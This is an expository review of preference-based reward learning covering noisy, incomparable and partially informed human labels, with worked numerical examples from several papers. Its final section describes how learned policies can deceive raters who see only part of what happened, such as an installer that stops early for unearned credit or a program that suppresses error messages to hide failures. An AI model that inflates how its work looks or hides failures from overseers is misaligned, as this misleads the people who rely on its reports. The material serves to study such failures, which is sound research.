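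Response times can add a second equation for each pair. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses a model in which noisy evidence builds up at a rate Δ until it reaches a threshold a. The log-odds are 2aΔ and the average decision time is a · tanh(aΔ)/Δ, which together determine a and Δ. For example, log-odds of 2 with an average time of 0.76 give a = 1 and Δ = 1, while the same log-odds with a time of 3.05 give a = 2 and Δ = 0.5. This helps if sharpness varies because raters are more cautious about some pairs. But if a mistake is hard to spot, the evidence builds up slowly, and in this model that looks the same as a small difference in reward.

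A weaker goal is to learn only which option people really prefer. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) point out that noisy choices can't reveal even this without assumptions about the noise. They prove that a simple condition on the distribution of response times can replace those assumptions.

Otherwise, designers have to make the comparison easier, for example by giving raters more time or pointing out possible mistakes. Xing argues that such help is useful only as far as it raises β on the pairs that matter, and that collecting more of the same labels can't replace it.

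### Raters who call two options incomparable

Some pairs are hard even for a rater who sees everything relevant, because each option is better in its own way. Suppose one car journey is fast but risky and another is slow but safe. If the rater answered "can't tell", Christiano and colleagues would have discarded the pair, but the learner could use that answer to find where two objectives conflict.

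Treating this answer as a tie would be wrong. If the journeys had equal rewards, a slightly faster version of the risky one would have a higher reward than the safe one. But a rater who can't weigh speed against safety will probably still decline to choose. No single reward can describe this, because giving each journey one number always makes one of them better or both equal.

In *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*, Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025) describe such judgements as a partial order, which ranks some pairs of trajectories and leaves others incomparable. They replace the single reward with several objectives, such as speed and safety. One trajectory is better than another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. If each trajectory is better than the other on some objective, the two are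 incomparable.

Many sets of objectives can reproduce the same judgements. Drago and colleagues show that finding the smallest such set is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast for every large set of trajectories. Unless a widely held belief in complexity theory is false, no fast method can even approximate the smallest number of objectives to within a factor of n^(1−ε) for every set of n trajectories, for any ε > 0.

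They offer a fast method that may use more objectives than necessary. It finds the size w of the largest group of trajectories in which no two can be compared. It then covers all trajectories with w chains, each ordered from worse to better, and extends each chain to a complete ranking by placing its members above everything they are incomparable with. Each ranking becomes one objective.

In the example with seven trajectories, w is 3. Two of the resulting rankings, from worst to best, are 3, 7, 1, 4, 5, 2, 6 and 1, 2, 4, 3, 7, 5, 6. Trajectory 7 ranks higher than trajectory 3 in both, so it is better. Trajectories 1 and 3 appear in opposite orders, so they are incomparable. These two rankings are enough to reproduce every judgement, so the third objective is unnecessary.

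As with the safe and risky actions, knowing the order of uncertain outcomes isn't enough to choose between policies, so Drago and colleagues call a policy better only if it does better under every assignment of values that fits the judgements. This is easy to check with a complete ranking. For each n, the better policy must be at least as likely as the other to produce one of the n best outcomes, and strictly more likely for some n. Suppose there are three outcomes. One policy leads to the best or the middle one with probability 0.5 each, and another leads to the best with probability 0.8 and the worst with probability 0.2. The second policy is more likely to produce the best outcome (0.8 against 0.5) but less likely to produce one of the best two (0.8 against 1), so neither policy is better. With a partial order, the check has to succeed for every complete ranking that agrees with it. Ten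 trajectories can have more than 3.6 million such rankings, and Drago and colleagues know of no fast method.

### What labels reveal about several hidden rewards

A follow-up, *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, extends the Bradley–Terry model to raters with several objectives. They can call one trajectory better, call it worse, call the two equal or call them incomparable. Let δ be the list of differences between the trajectories, one for each of d objectives. The probabilities of the four answers are proportional to

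- exp(½ · sum of δ) for "better",
- exp(−½ · sum of δ) for "worse",
- exp(a) for "equal",
- exp(γ · √d · spread of δ + b) for "incomparable".

The spread is the standard deviation of the differences, γ is the rater's sensitivity to conflict, and a and b set how readily the rater uses the last two answers. Suppose there are two objectives, with γ = 0.5, a = 1 and b = 0. If a trajectory is better by 4 on both, the rater calls it better 94% of the time. If it is better by 4 on one and worse by 4 on the other, the rater calls the pair incomparable 78% of the time. With one objective and only the first two answers, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

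The probabilities depend on the objectives only through their sum and their spread. To find out what this leaves undetermined, Drago and three co-authors assume that every objective is a weighted sum of k known features and that the compared pairs are varied enough. This requires at least k(k + 1)/2 different combinations of feature differences, which is 55 for ten features.

With one objective, the labels identify the reward just as well as a Bradley–Terry rater's labels would. With two, they determine the sum of the objectives exactly, but not which objective is which. They also can't separate γ from the size of the conflict. Suppose a trajectory is better by 5 on speed and by 1 on safety, and the rater's γ is 0.5. A learner that assumes γ = 1 halves the gap between the objectives and infers 4 and 2. One that assumes γ = 0.25 doubles the gap and infers 7 and −1, which makes the trajectory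 appear worse on one objective when it is better on both.

With three or more objectives, a learner can't recover the individual objectives. Differences of 2, −1 and −1 sum to 0 and their squares sum to 6, and the same is true of differences of about 1.73, −1.73 and 0. The learner therefore can't tell whether the trajectory gains on one objective and loses on two, or gains on one, loses on one and leaves the third unchanged. More generally, rotating the objectives together in any way that preserves their sum leaves every label probability unchanged.

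Fitting the model is also harder than fitting a single reward, because the loss isn't convex and training may settle on a local optimum. Non-convexity is provably unavoidable for any reasonable model of such raters with two or more objectives, because an incomparable pair looks the same whether the first trajectory is faster and the second safer, or the reverse.

The analysis assumes that designers know the number of objectives and that raters say "incomparable" because those objectives conflict. A rater who didn't notice a difference might give the same answer, and the learner would infer a conflict that doesn't exist. The only demonstration is a small grid world, so nobody yet knows how people would use the fourth answer.

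The learner can find some good policies even without knowing the individual objectives. A policy that is best for the equally weighted sum of the learned objectives is also best for that of the true ones. With two objectives, the learner can choose any weights. As long as it hasn't set γ too low, the resulting policy is best for some weighting of the true objectives, although the learner may miss policies that strongly favour one objective. With three, moderately unequal weights still give a policy that no other policy can improve on for one true objective without making another worse. More extreme weights give policies that meet this standard only approximately. With more than three, the guarantee covers only weights close to equal, and that range shrinks as the number of objectives grows.

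## Wrong labels: simulated teachers and human datasets

Some wrong labels have nothing to do with how hard a pair is to judge, as when a rater presses the wrong key. Suppose this happens with the same probability e on every pair, and let p be the probability that the rater really prefers A to B. The dataset records a preference for A if the rater prefers A and the label is right, or if the rater prefers B and the label flips. The observed probability is therefore

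q = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p.

Christiano and colleagues assume that people answer at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers are right by chance, so e = 0.05.

As long as e is below one half, q is above one half exactly when p is, so the majority still picks the better option. But flips make differences look smaller. With e = 0.1, true log-odds of 2 appear as 1.4, true log-odds of 6 appear as 2.2, and the apparent log-odds can never exceed log(0.9/0.1), which is also about 2.2.

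The compressed differences no longer add up. Suppose β = 1, A's return is 3 above B's, and B's is 3 above C's. Each gap of 3 appears as about 1.8, and the two sum to about 3.7, but the gap from comparing A with C directly is only 2.2. The labels therefore fail the cycle test, and no Bradley–Terry reward fits them exactly. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the fitted gaps are about 1.5 each. The model then predicts that the higher return is preferred 81% of the time in neighbouring pairs and 95% of the time for A against C, compared with 86% and 90% in the data.

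The fitted order is still correct here. When raters compare all pairs equally often, the fitted scores increase with the number of wins, and an option with a higher return always wins more comparisons.

The compression can still lead a learner to choose the wrong action when outcomes are uncertain. The risky action described earlier wins r one time in five and otherwise loses 10, so it is worth taking only if r is above 40. If r = 50 and β = 0.1, the true log-odds are 5 for the win over the safe outcome and 1 for the safe outcome over the loss. Flipping 10% of the labels reduces these to 2.1 and 0.78. A learner that does not account for the flips then estimates r at about 28, relative to a loss of 10, and takes the safe action.

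If e is known, the learner can correct for the flips by using e + (1 − 2e)p as its predicted probability in the loss. With unlimited data, this recovers the true differences. With limited data, flips increase the number of labels needed, especially for large differences. At e = 0.1, estimating log-odds of 2 to a given accuracy takes about 2.3 times as many labels as without flips, and estimating log-odds of 6 takes about 58 times as many. A rater with log-odds of 6 makes a genuine mistake only about once in 400 comparisons, and these mistakes are hard to distinguish from the much more frequent flips.

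### Estimating the flip rate

Labels on a single pair can't determine the flip rate e. If 80% of them favour A, the rater's log-odds of preferring A may be 1.4 with no flips, or 1.9 with 10% of labels flipped. The rater may also always prefer A, with 20% of labels flipped.

Three options with different returns are enough to identify the flip rate e if the remaining mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry model with the same β for every pair. For each candidate e, the learner can undo the flips by calculating p = (q − e)/(1 − 2e), then add up the corrected log-odds around the cycle. In the example with gaps of 3, the sum is about 1.5 if the learner assumes no flips and zero only at e = 0.1.

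The calculation is unreliable if sharpness also varies from pair to pair, because that variation can produce the same nonzero sum. A safer method is to include pairs where nobody could sincerely prefer the worse option and count how often raters choose it anyway. In the van study, preferring to hit a sheep was a mistake of this kind. This method measures e without assuming a noise formula, but it does assume that flips are as common on ordinary pairs as on obvious ones.

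### The simulated teachers of B-Pref

Researchers rarely know what reward a person has in mind, so they often test their methods on programs that imitate imperfect raters. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced a widely used set of these programs, called teachers. Each teacher has access to the hidden reward and departs from error-free labelling in one way.

| Teacher | How it labels a pair | Does the majority follow the order of returns? |
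|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Picks the higher return | Yes |
| Mistake | Picks the higher return, then flips 10% of labels | Yes |
| Stoc | Follows the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1 | Yes |
| Equal | Reports a tie if the returns differ by less than a threshold | Yes, apart from the ties |
| Skip | Gives no label if both returns are below a threshold | Yes, on the pairs it labels |
| Myopic | Gives earlier steps less weight, by a factor of 0.9 per step | Not always |

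The Equal teacher's ties can still help reveal the order of returns. With a threshold of 1, the teacher reports ties between returns of 0 and 0.6 and between 0.6 and 1.2, but it prefers 1.2 to 0. Together, these three labels reveal the full order. They also give some cardinal information, since they show which differences exceed a fixed amount. The Skip teacher does lose information, because a learner never finds out which of two poor fragments is worse.

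The Myopic teacher is the only one that can favour the lower-return fragment in most of its labels for a pair. Suppose one fragment has rewards of 10 and then 0, and another has 0 and then 9.5. The first has the higher return, but the teacher gives earlier rewards less weight, so it scores the first 9 and the second 9.5. Collecting more labels would not correct this error. In a 50-step clip, the last ten steps would have about two thirds of the total weight. This matters little for repetitive behaviour, such as steady walking, but a lot when an early action decides the outcome.

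Lee and colleagues trained two walking robots and two robot arms with two methods, PrefPPO and PEBBLE. PrefPPO is a modern version of Christiano and colleagues' loop. PEBBLE first has the robot explore varied behaviour without labels, then reuses all its past experience, rescored with the latest learned reward. Both methods did fairly well with the Oracle, Equal and Skip teachers but often poorly with Mistake and Stoc. On the four-legged Quadruped, the Equal and Skip teachers gave better results than the Oracle.

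Flipping 10% of the labels did serious damage, even though flips at that rate preserve the majority order. A majority helps little when each pair gets only one label, and a large network may change its reward to fit a single flip on a clear pair. Lee and colleagues softened the labels so that the network no longer trained towards complete certainty, but this did not help.

Researchers still use these simulated teachers. In *To Go Far, Go Together*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained robots for simulated users who prefer different speeds and styles. Their method starts training for one user from a policy trained for another. In one speed task with 12 users, B-Pref noise reduced average satisfaction from 0.51 to 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 100 users, average satisfaction was almost the same without noise (0.51) and with it (0.52). But they trained every reward network until it predicted at least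 90% of error-free test labels correctly, so the experiment provides little evidence about noise that ruins the learned reward.

### Mistakes that depend on the pair

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, studied teachers whose mistakes depend on what the clips contain. They defined several kinds of noise:

- Similarity noise affects pairs of trajectories that are close together, measured either directly or after a network has compressed them.
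- Magnitude noise depends on differences in a chosen feature, such as how much force the joints apply.
- Margin noise affects pairs that the current learned reward scores almost equally.
- Hybrid noise combines margin noise with one of the others.

The main tests used a two-legged Walker, HalfCheetah and Quadruped, with 10% to 40% of the labels wrong and five runs per setting. A further check used three robot-arm tasks. As a baseline, the experimenters flipped the same share of labels at random.

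RIME filters out suspicious labels by comparing each label with the reward network's prediction. It keeps the labels that agree well enough and reverses some of those that disagree strongly. This works for a random flip on a clear pair. If the network gives the better option a probability of 0.99, the penalty is 0.01 for a correct label and 4.6 for a flipped one. But if the probability is 0.55, the penalties are 0.60 and 0.80, which are too close for a filter to separate reliably. With margin noise, all the wrong labels are on close pairs like this one.

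Margin noise also breaks the rule that the majority picks the better option. That rule requires a flip rate below one half on every pair, not just on average. Under margin noise, the teacher always mislabels the pairs it selects, so a dataset with 10% wrong labels contains pairs on which every label would be wrong.

The table shows the final returns for HalfCheetah with 30% wrong labels. PEBBLE, RUNE and SURF do not filter out wrong labels. RUNE encourages the robot to explore where its reward networks disagree, and SURF uses its learned reward to label additional pairs.

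| Wrong labels | RIME | PEBBLE | RUNE | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 473 | 466 | 456 | 201 |
| Similarity (direct distance) | 381 | 399 | 437 | 158 |
| Magnitude | 440 | 307 | 370 | 206 |
| Margin | 182 | 322 | 413 | 213 |
| Similarity and margin | 295 | 514 | 353 | 195 |

RIME had the highest score for random flips and the lowest for margin noise, with returns of 309 and 2 when 40% of the labels were wrong. SURF probably did poorly because it copies the mistakes in its learned reward into its additional labels. RIME often handled magnitude noise better than random flips, which Li and colleagues suggest is because the mistakes follow a pattern its filter can detect.

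Filtering still seems to help on Walker and Quadruped. On Quadruped with 10% margin noise, RIME scored 460, and the best of the other methods scored 297. Across seven kinds of noise and four noise rates, at least one of the three methods without a filter beat RIME in 24 of 28 cases on HalfCheetah, 13 on Walker and 8 on Quadruped. If all four methods were equally good, this would happen in about 21 of 28 cases. The individual scores are uncertain, because the standard deviation across runs was often above 100.

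The share of wrong labels poorly predicts the damage they do. Li and colleagues also had vision-language models compare images of a pole balancing on a cart. The smallest model got 45.8% of the labels wrong, mostly on pairs with very similar pole angles. The policy trained on its labels had a return of −201, compared with −2,237 for a policy trained with the same share of labels flipped at random. Confusing two nearly equal angles does little harm to the learned reward, whereas preferring a fallen pole to an upright one does a lot. The larger models made far fewer mistakes, but those mistakes did more harm than random flips. In a harder task, moving a football into a goal, the models got 30% to 46% of the labels wrong and no policy solved the task.

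If designers know what kind of mistake raters make, they can discard the pairs most likely to be mislabeled. Li and colleagues tested this on Walker with similarity noise by removing the most similar pairs. With a known noise rate, removing that share of the pairs consistently gave better results than RIME's filter alone. With an unknown rate, keeping only the least similar half gave better results at noise rates of 30% and 40%. But designers rarely know what kind of mistake to expect, and these experiments involved no human raters.

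### Human labels that contradict the benchmark

Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, checked human labels against a benchmark's reward. The labels compare clips of a simulated robot hand manipulating a pen. They contradict the reward in 60% of cases in the pen-human dataset and 55% in the pen-cloned dataset. Yang and colleagues describe this labelling as exceptionally noisy.

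Carelessness alone doesn't explain these figures well. A rater who guesses should agree with the benchmark's reward about half the time, and one who tries to follow it but often slips should agree at least that often. A set of 100 guessed labels would have about a 3% chance of contradicting the benchmark 60% of the time or more, and a set of 1,000 would almost never do so. Unless there were only a few labels, something must have pushed the raters systematically away from the benchmark.

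One possibility is that the raters valued something other than the benchmark's return, in which case their labels would be correct and the return would be the wrong standard for judging them. Suppose the pen starts near its target position in one clip and drifts away, with rewards of 3, 2 and 1, while in another it starts far away and ends at the target, with rewards of 0, 1 and 3. The benchmark favours the first clip by 6 to 4, but a person may well prefer the second because the hand is improving. The raters in the van study also gave a lot of weight to where a clip ended.

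Raters could also make systematic errors. For example, a camera angle could make a badly aligned pen look well aligned to every rater. Asking several people about the same pairs would distinguish guesses from shared judgements, but raters might agree either because they value the same thing or because the same illusion misled them. To find out which, the experimenters would have to show the clips from another angle or ask raters for their reasons. It would also help to know whether the contradictions are mostly on pairs with nearly equal returns, where even careful raters make mistakes.

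Some policies trained on these labels scored surprisingly well on the benchmark. Yang and colleagues' method, FB-PbRL, scored 70.2 on pen-human and 89.0 on pen-cloned. An earlier method, DPPO, scored 76.3 and 75.1, while another, LiRE, scored 4.5 and 14.4. Methods that learn from recorded behaviour can do well even with a wrong reward if the recordings are good and the policy stays close to them, so the high scores don't show that the labels contain the benchmark's reward. Yang and colleagues used other tasks for their main tests to avoid this problem.

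They also flipped labels at random on Quadruped and found that performance dropped as the share of wrong labels approached 50%. They conclude that label quality is the main limit on their method in the pen tasks. But this experiment only shows the effect of random flips on a different robot. If the human labels contradict the benchmark because people want something else, correcting them to match the benchmark would remove the information the labels were supposed to provide.

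At lower flip rates, FB-PbRL was fairly robust. Its scores on Quadruped fell gradually, and with 20% of labels flipped it still did better than the other methods. It first learns from unlabelled recordings to turn each fragment into a vector, then uses the labels to find a direction z that points towards the preferred fragments. The loss depends on the cosine similarity between z and each fragment's vector, which lies between −1 and 1, so the penalty for one label cannot exceed log(1 + exp(2)), or about 2.1. This cap probably helps in the same way as Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random answers.

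### Learning only which policy is better

Another remedy is to avoid using the sizes of differences altogether. Zhang and Ying, in *Sign-SZPO*, train a policy without fitting a reward or assuming a particular noise formula. Their method adjusts the policy's parameters θ directly. It repeats these steps:

1. Draw a random direction v and make a slightly changed policy with parameters θ + μv, where μ is a small number.
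2. Run both policies and ask raters which did better.
3. If the majority prefers the changed policy, move θ a little along v. Otherwise, move it a little in the opposite direction.

Let V(θ) be the policy's value and ∇V its gradient, the direction in which the value rises fastest. For a small change,

V(θ + μv) − V(θ) ≈ μ · (∇V · v).

The sign of the difference therefore shows whether v points uphill. Suppose the gradient is (3, 1) and v is (1, −2). Their inner product is 1, so moving along v helps, even though the second parameter moves the wrong way. If v is (−1, 1), the inner product is −2, and the method moves opposite to v. Over many random directions, the parts of the steps perpendicular to the gradient cancel, and the average step follows the gradient.

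The theory assumes that the probability of preferring an option rises smoothly with its advantage in return, that its slope is positive when the advantage is zero, and that the probabilities for opposite differences add up to 1. Flipping a fixed share e of the labels preserves these properties when e is below one half, and the method doesn't need to estimate e. The flips only make the curve less steep, by a factor of 1 − 2e. By Zhang and Ying's bound, about 56% more comparisons per update would make up for this when e = 0.1.

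The method can still go wrong when outcomes are uncertain, because a better policy doesn't always win more comparisons. In an example from Zhang and Ying, one policy always earns 1. The other earns 2 with probability 0.3 and otherwise takes a gamble that yields 5 with probability 0.2 and 0 with probability 0.8. The second policy has a higher value, 1.3, but its outcome is better in only 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 44% of comparisons, so an error-free rater prefers the worse policy most of the time. A Bradley–Terry rater with β = 1 prefers the better policy 50.7% of the time, because it chooses 5 over 1 more reliably than 1 over 0. If the probability of preferring an outcome rose linearly with the difference in return, the majority would always favour the better policy.

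To reduce this problem, raters can compare the average returns of batches of trajectories from each policy. As the batches grow, the averages get closer to the policies' values. Zhang and Ying prove that the method then approaches a policy that small changes no longer improve, although a very different policy might still be better. But people may find it hard to judge the average of a large batch.

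The main experiments used HalfCheetah and Hopper, a one-legged robot. Simulated raters followed either the Bradley–Terry model or a straight-line formula. All the competing methods in the table assumed the Bradley–Terry model. ZPG, an earlier method by Zhang and Ying, also changes the policy in random directions but uses the estimated size of each difference. Each cell gives the final return with Bradley–Terry raters, then with straight-line raters.

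| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 / 1,542 | 3,055 / 3,006 |
| ZPG | 1,734 / 1,346 | 3,079 / 2,831 |
| DPO with fresh comparisons | 537 / 305 | 1,250 / 1,213 |
| Learned reward, then policy | 9 / −37 | 195 / 195 |

ZPG had the highest returns when its formula was right, and Sign-SZPO had the highest when that formula was wrong. On HalfCheetah, the wrong formula lowered ZPG's return by 388 and Sign-SZPO's by only 47. ZPG still did well because the wrong formula changes only the length of each step, not its direction.

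The learned reward does almost as badly when the noise formula is right, so the formula explains little of its poor performance. The method collected all its comparisons before training the policy, an approach that had already worked badly in Christiano and colleagues' experiments.

Sign-SZPO also needs far more labels than most projects could collect from people. Each of the 1,000 updates used one pair of trajectories, and 101 simulated raters judged each pair, for a total of 101,000 labels. Christiano and colleagues needed 700 for most of their robot tasks. Sign-SZPO uses each label for only one update, whereas a reward network can reuse old labels throughout training. Zhang and Ying have not yet tested Sign-SZPO with human raters.

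## Raters who see only part of what happened

The raters fooled by the robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object were careful and had clear preferences, but the video didn't show what the hand was really doing. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out what labels reveal when raters see only part of a trajectory and guess the rest. More time or attention would not help these raters, because the facts they need are absent from what they see.

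The analysis starts with raters who see everything, in tasks of fixed length where rewards depend on the states the agent visits. As Skalse and colleagues showed, unlimited Bradley–Terry labels with a known β then determine all returns up to one constant, and hence the best policy.

### From true returns to believed returns

Now suppose the rater sees an observation o, such as a log file or a video from one angle. Let B(s | o) be the probability that the rater gives to trajectory s after seeing o. The believed return is the average of the true returns, weighted by these probabilities:

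H(o) = sum over s of B(s | o) · G(s).

Lang and colleagues assume that the rater follows the Bradley–Terry model, but with believed returns instead of true ones. The log-odds of preferring o to o′ are then β · [H(o) − H(o′)], so unlimited labels determine all the believed returns up to an additive constant.

Believed returns are a linear function of true returns, H = BG, where the matrix B contains the rater's beliefs, with a row for each observation and a column for each trajectory. Changing the true returns from G to G + D changes the believed returns by BD. If BD has the same value for every observation, all differences in believed return stay the same, so the label probabilities do too, and the change is invisible. Otherwise, at least one label probability changes.

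Adding the same number to all returns is one such change, and it is harmless, but others can change which policy is best. Suppose a program must free up space on a computer by deleting either temporary files or the user's photos. Either way, the rater sees only a message that space is now free, and thinks it 80% likely that the program deleted temporary files. The table gives two possible sets of returns.

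| | First possibility | Second possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Delete temporary files | 5 | 0 |
| Delete photos | −10 | 10 |
| Believed return after the message | 2 | 2 |
| Do nothing (the rater can see this) | 0 | 0 |

With β = 1, the rater prefers the message to doing nothing 88% of the time in both cases, but the best policy deletes temporary files in the first case and photos in the second. The rater's preferences are the same because the returns differ by −5 for the temporary files and +20 for the photos, which average to zero (0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 20 = 0). Any multiple of this change would also leave the preferences the same, so the labels would fit even if deleting the photos had a return of a million. The learner can't rule this out from the labels alone, though a person would reject it at once.

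### Looking good instead of doing well

The usual training method makes things worse because it ignores the rater's beliefs. The reward network takes the full trajectory as input, while the rater judged only the observation. Lang and colleagues show that if each trajectory always produces the same observation, a learner with unlimited data assigns each trajectory its believed return, up to a constant. The policy then maximises the average believed return. The same happens with DPO.

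In one of their examples, a program installs a software package and may then try to install a second one, which succeeds half the time. Not counting the reward for the first package, a successful second installation is worth 5 and a failed one −1. By default the log reports only failures of the second installation, so a success looks the same as not trying. The program can also print a long log that proves the success, but the rater dislikes reading it, so a success is then worth only 4.

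The results depend on how likely the rater thinks it is that a silent log means a successful installation. The table compares a trusting rater, who puts this at 90%, with a suspicious one, who puts it at 10%.

| Policy | True value | Believed value, trusting rater | Believed value, suspicious rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the first package | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Try the second, default log | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
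| Try the second, long log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The best policy is to try the second package with the default log. With the trusting rater, the learner instead stops early and gets credit for work it never did. With the suspicious rater, it prints the long log, even though the log's drawbacks outweigh its benefits. The learner switches between these two policies when the rater's trust is 30%. No level of trust leads to the best policy, because a success with the default log looks exactly like stopping to the rater, and a failure looks worse.

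Lang and colleagues define two kinds of failure. A trajectory's overestimation is the amount by which its believed return exceeds its true return, or zero if it doesn't. Its underestimation is the amount by which its believed return falls short of its true return, or zero if it doesn't. A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation and believed value are both higher than the best policy's. It shows overjustification if its average underestimation and true value are both lower than the best policy's.

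They prove that at least one of these failures must occur if the learned policy is truly worse than the best one and the best one does not maximise believed value. For any policy,

believed value − true value = average overestimation − average underestimation.

The learned policy has a higher believed value and a lower true value than the best policy, so the gap between its believed and true values is larger. Its average overestimation must therefore be higher, or its average underestimation lower. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as an inequality in which the gap grows by at least as much as the true value falls. When the installer stops early, its true value falls by 2 and the gap grows by 4.75.

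The definitions concern only errors in the rater's estimates, although their names suggest motives. Stopping early counts as overjustification even though the program does nothing to justify itself. The best policy has an average underestimation of 0.25 because the trusting rater slightly undervalues silent successes. A program that stops early has no successes to undervalue, so its underestimation is zero.

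A second example shows how suspicious a rater must be to keep a program from hiding failures by suppressing error messages. A visible failure is worth 5 less than stopping, and a hidden failure is worth 6 less because the rater also dislikes the concealment. When the log shows no errors, the rater suspects a hidden failure with probability h, which lowers the rater's estimate of the return by 6h. Hiding a failure therefore looks better to the rater than showing it unless h is above 5/6. In simulations with a synthetic rater, the learned policy switched exactly at this threshold.

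The failures would disappear if the rater knew which policy was running, knew how the environment works and reasoned perfectly. Believed returns would then be right on average for every policy. For example, a rater who knew that the installer always stops early would give it no credit for a silent log. Lang and colleagues consider such a rater unrealistic. Fresh labels, which protected the Atari agents, are not a reliable substitute, because a program that skips work leaves only a silent log.

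### When a correct model of beliefs is enough

Suppose the learner knows the rater's beliefs. It can then predict each label from the believed returns under its own reward, and adjust the reward until the predictions match. With unlimited data, only the invisible changes remain undetermined. Since the returns also have to be sums of state rewards, the ambiguity consists of the changes that satisfy two conditions:

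- They leave every believed return the same, apart from a shared constant.
- Some change to the rewards of individual states can produce them.

Shaping can change the rewards while changing the returns only by a constant, so it doesn't count as ambiguity here. The remaining ambiguity is uncertainty about what the rater wants.

The first condition alone rules out all harmful changes if the beliefs are merely noisy in the right way. Suppose two equally likely outcomes have returns of −1 and 2, and the rater sees a clue that is right two times in three. The believed return is 0 if the clue points to the first outcome and 1 if it points to the second. The learner knows that the believed difference is a third of the true one, so it multiplies 1 by 3 to recover the true difference. This works even if the learner doesn't know which clue the rater saw, as long as it knows how often clues mislead.

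It isn't enough for every outcome to produce clues with different frequencies. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely and produce three clues with these probabilities:

| | Clue 1 | Clue 2 | Clue 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome X | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Outcome Y | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Outcome Z | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 |

Adding 1 to the returns of X and Y and subtracting 2 from the return of Z leaves every believed return unchanged, because Z's clue frequencies are the average of X's and Y's.

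If observations are deterministic and some trajectories look alike, there are fewer observations than trajectories. Some changes to the returns then always cancel out in the rater's beliefs, so the learner has to rely on the second condition. That condition is enough in the example with the long log. The rater can see a failed attempt at the second package both with and without the first one installed, and the difference in return gives the value of the first package, which determines the return for stopping after it. The trusting rater's believed return for a silent log is 4.5 higher than the return for stopping there. Since this rater thinks a success is 90% likely, a success must be worth 4.5/0.9 = 5, and the learner finds the best policy.

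Timing can also separate states that look alike. Suppose a robot is out of the rater's sight in one of two rooms. If it is gone for one step, the rater thinks it was 80% likely to be in the first room. If it is gone for two steps, the rater thinks the two rooms are equally likely. Once other comparisons have fixed the rewards of the visible states, changing the rooms' rewards by x and y leaves the expected reward of the one-step absence the same only if 0.8x + 0.2y = 0, and that of the two-step absence only if x + y = 0. Both equations hold only when x and y are zero.

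In the example with suppressed error messages, the labels leave a dangerous ambiguity. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the program suppressed errors, so the labels determine only a weighted average of the returns in the two cases. The learned reward can make suppression arbitrarily attractive, provided that it makes success without suppression less attractive to compensate.

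Lang and colleagues tested both kinds of learner in four settings of these two tasks, again with a synthetic rater. The learner that ignored the rater's beliefs never found the best policy. The learner that was given those beliefs found it in three settings, though one of these successes was luck, because the labels did not determine which policy was best. In the fourth setting, the policy it learned still suppressed the errors.

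Knowing the rater's beliefs can even lead a learner to a worse choice. Suppose deleting the temporary files and deleting the photos are both worth 2, and moving files to another drive, which the rater can see, is worth 3. A learner that ignores beliefs gives all three their correct returns and moves the files. One that models the beliefs might infer returns of 1 for the temporary files and 6 for the photos, which fit the labels equally well, and delete the photos. It needs another rule for choosing among the rewards that fit, or a policy that is cautious about all of them.

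Nobody knows a rater's beliefs exactly. If there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes at most a proportional error in the inferred returns, but the constant of proportionality can be large. With the installer's trusting rater, a learner that assumes 80% trust instead of 90% infers that a success is worth 5.6 and still picks the best policy. With the suspicious rater, a learner that assumes 20% trust instead of 10% infers 2.5 and prints the long log.

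### Beliefs about features

People don't form probabilities over whole sequences of states. A follow-up paper, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025), therefore describes beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code is simple or contains a security flaw. The true return is a weighted sum of the features that are present, and the believed return is the same weighted sum over the features the rater thinks are present.

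Suppose a rater judges several pieces of code and never notices a security flaw. The weight the rater places on flaws then never affects a judgement, so a reward that favours flaws fits the judgements as well as one that penalises them. If we add one piece of code with a flaw that the rater does notice, the judgements reveal the weight. The learner can then mark down the code whose flaw the rater missed, as long as it has access to what the rater believed about each piece.

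In general, the ambiguity disappears if the feature list of every possible trajectory is a weighted combination of feature lists that the rater believed in. The rater can misjudge many trajectories, but has to recognise each kind of problem at least some of the time. This condition assumes that the rater states the believed return as a number. Comparisons leave a constant undetermined, so they may not remove the ambiguity even when the condition holds. For example, if the rater believes that every compared piece of code is equally valid, the comparisons can't reveal how much validity is worth.

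The learner's model of the rater doesn't have to be exact. Lang and Forré prove that a broader model is enough if it can reproduce every combination of true and believed returns that the correct model allows, and if it leaves no ambiguity itself. In their example, a hand has to press a button on a two-by-two grid, and the rater sees the grid only from below. A learner that allows any reward for pressing can't rule out one that pays +1 in one arrangement of hand and button and −1 in its mirror image, because the two arrangements look alike from below and their rewards cancel out. If the learner instead assumes that mirror images have equal rewards, it recovers the return exactly, even if it doesn't describe the scene in the rater's own terms.

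Lang and Forré suggest building such a model in practice by using the internal representations of a large neural network as the features. If the rater only lacks information, the designers could train the reward on what the rater saw, then apply it to full trajectories. If the rater also understands less than the network does, the network would have to imitate the rater's more limited understanding, perhaps through a prompt or by using an earlier, less capable version. Lang and Forré call this part speculative and ask for experiments. Li, Liu and colleagues object that methods based on belief models need someone to specify the possible beliefs by hand, which does not extend to open-ended tasks.

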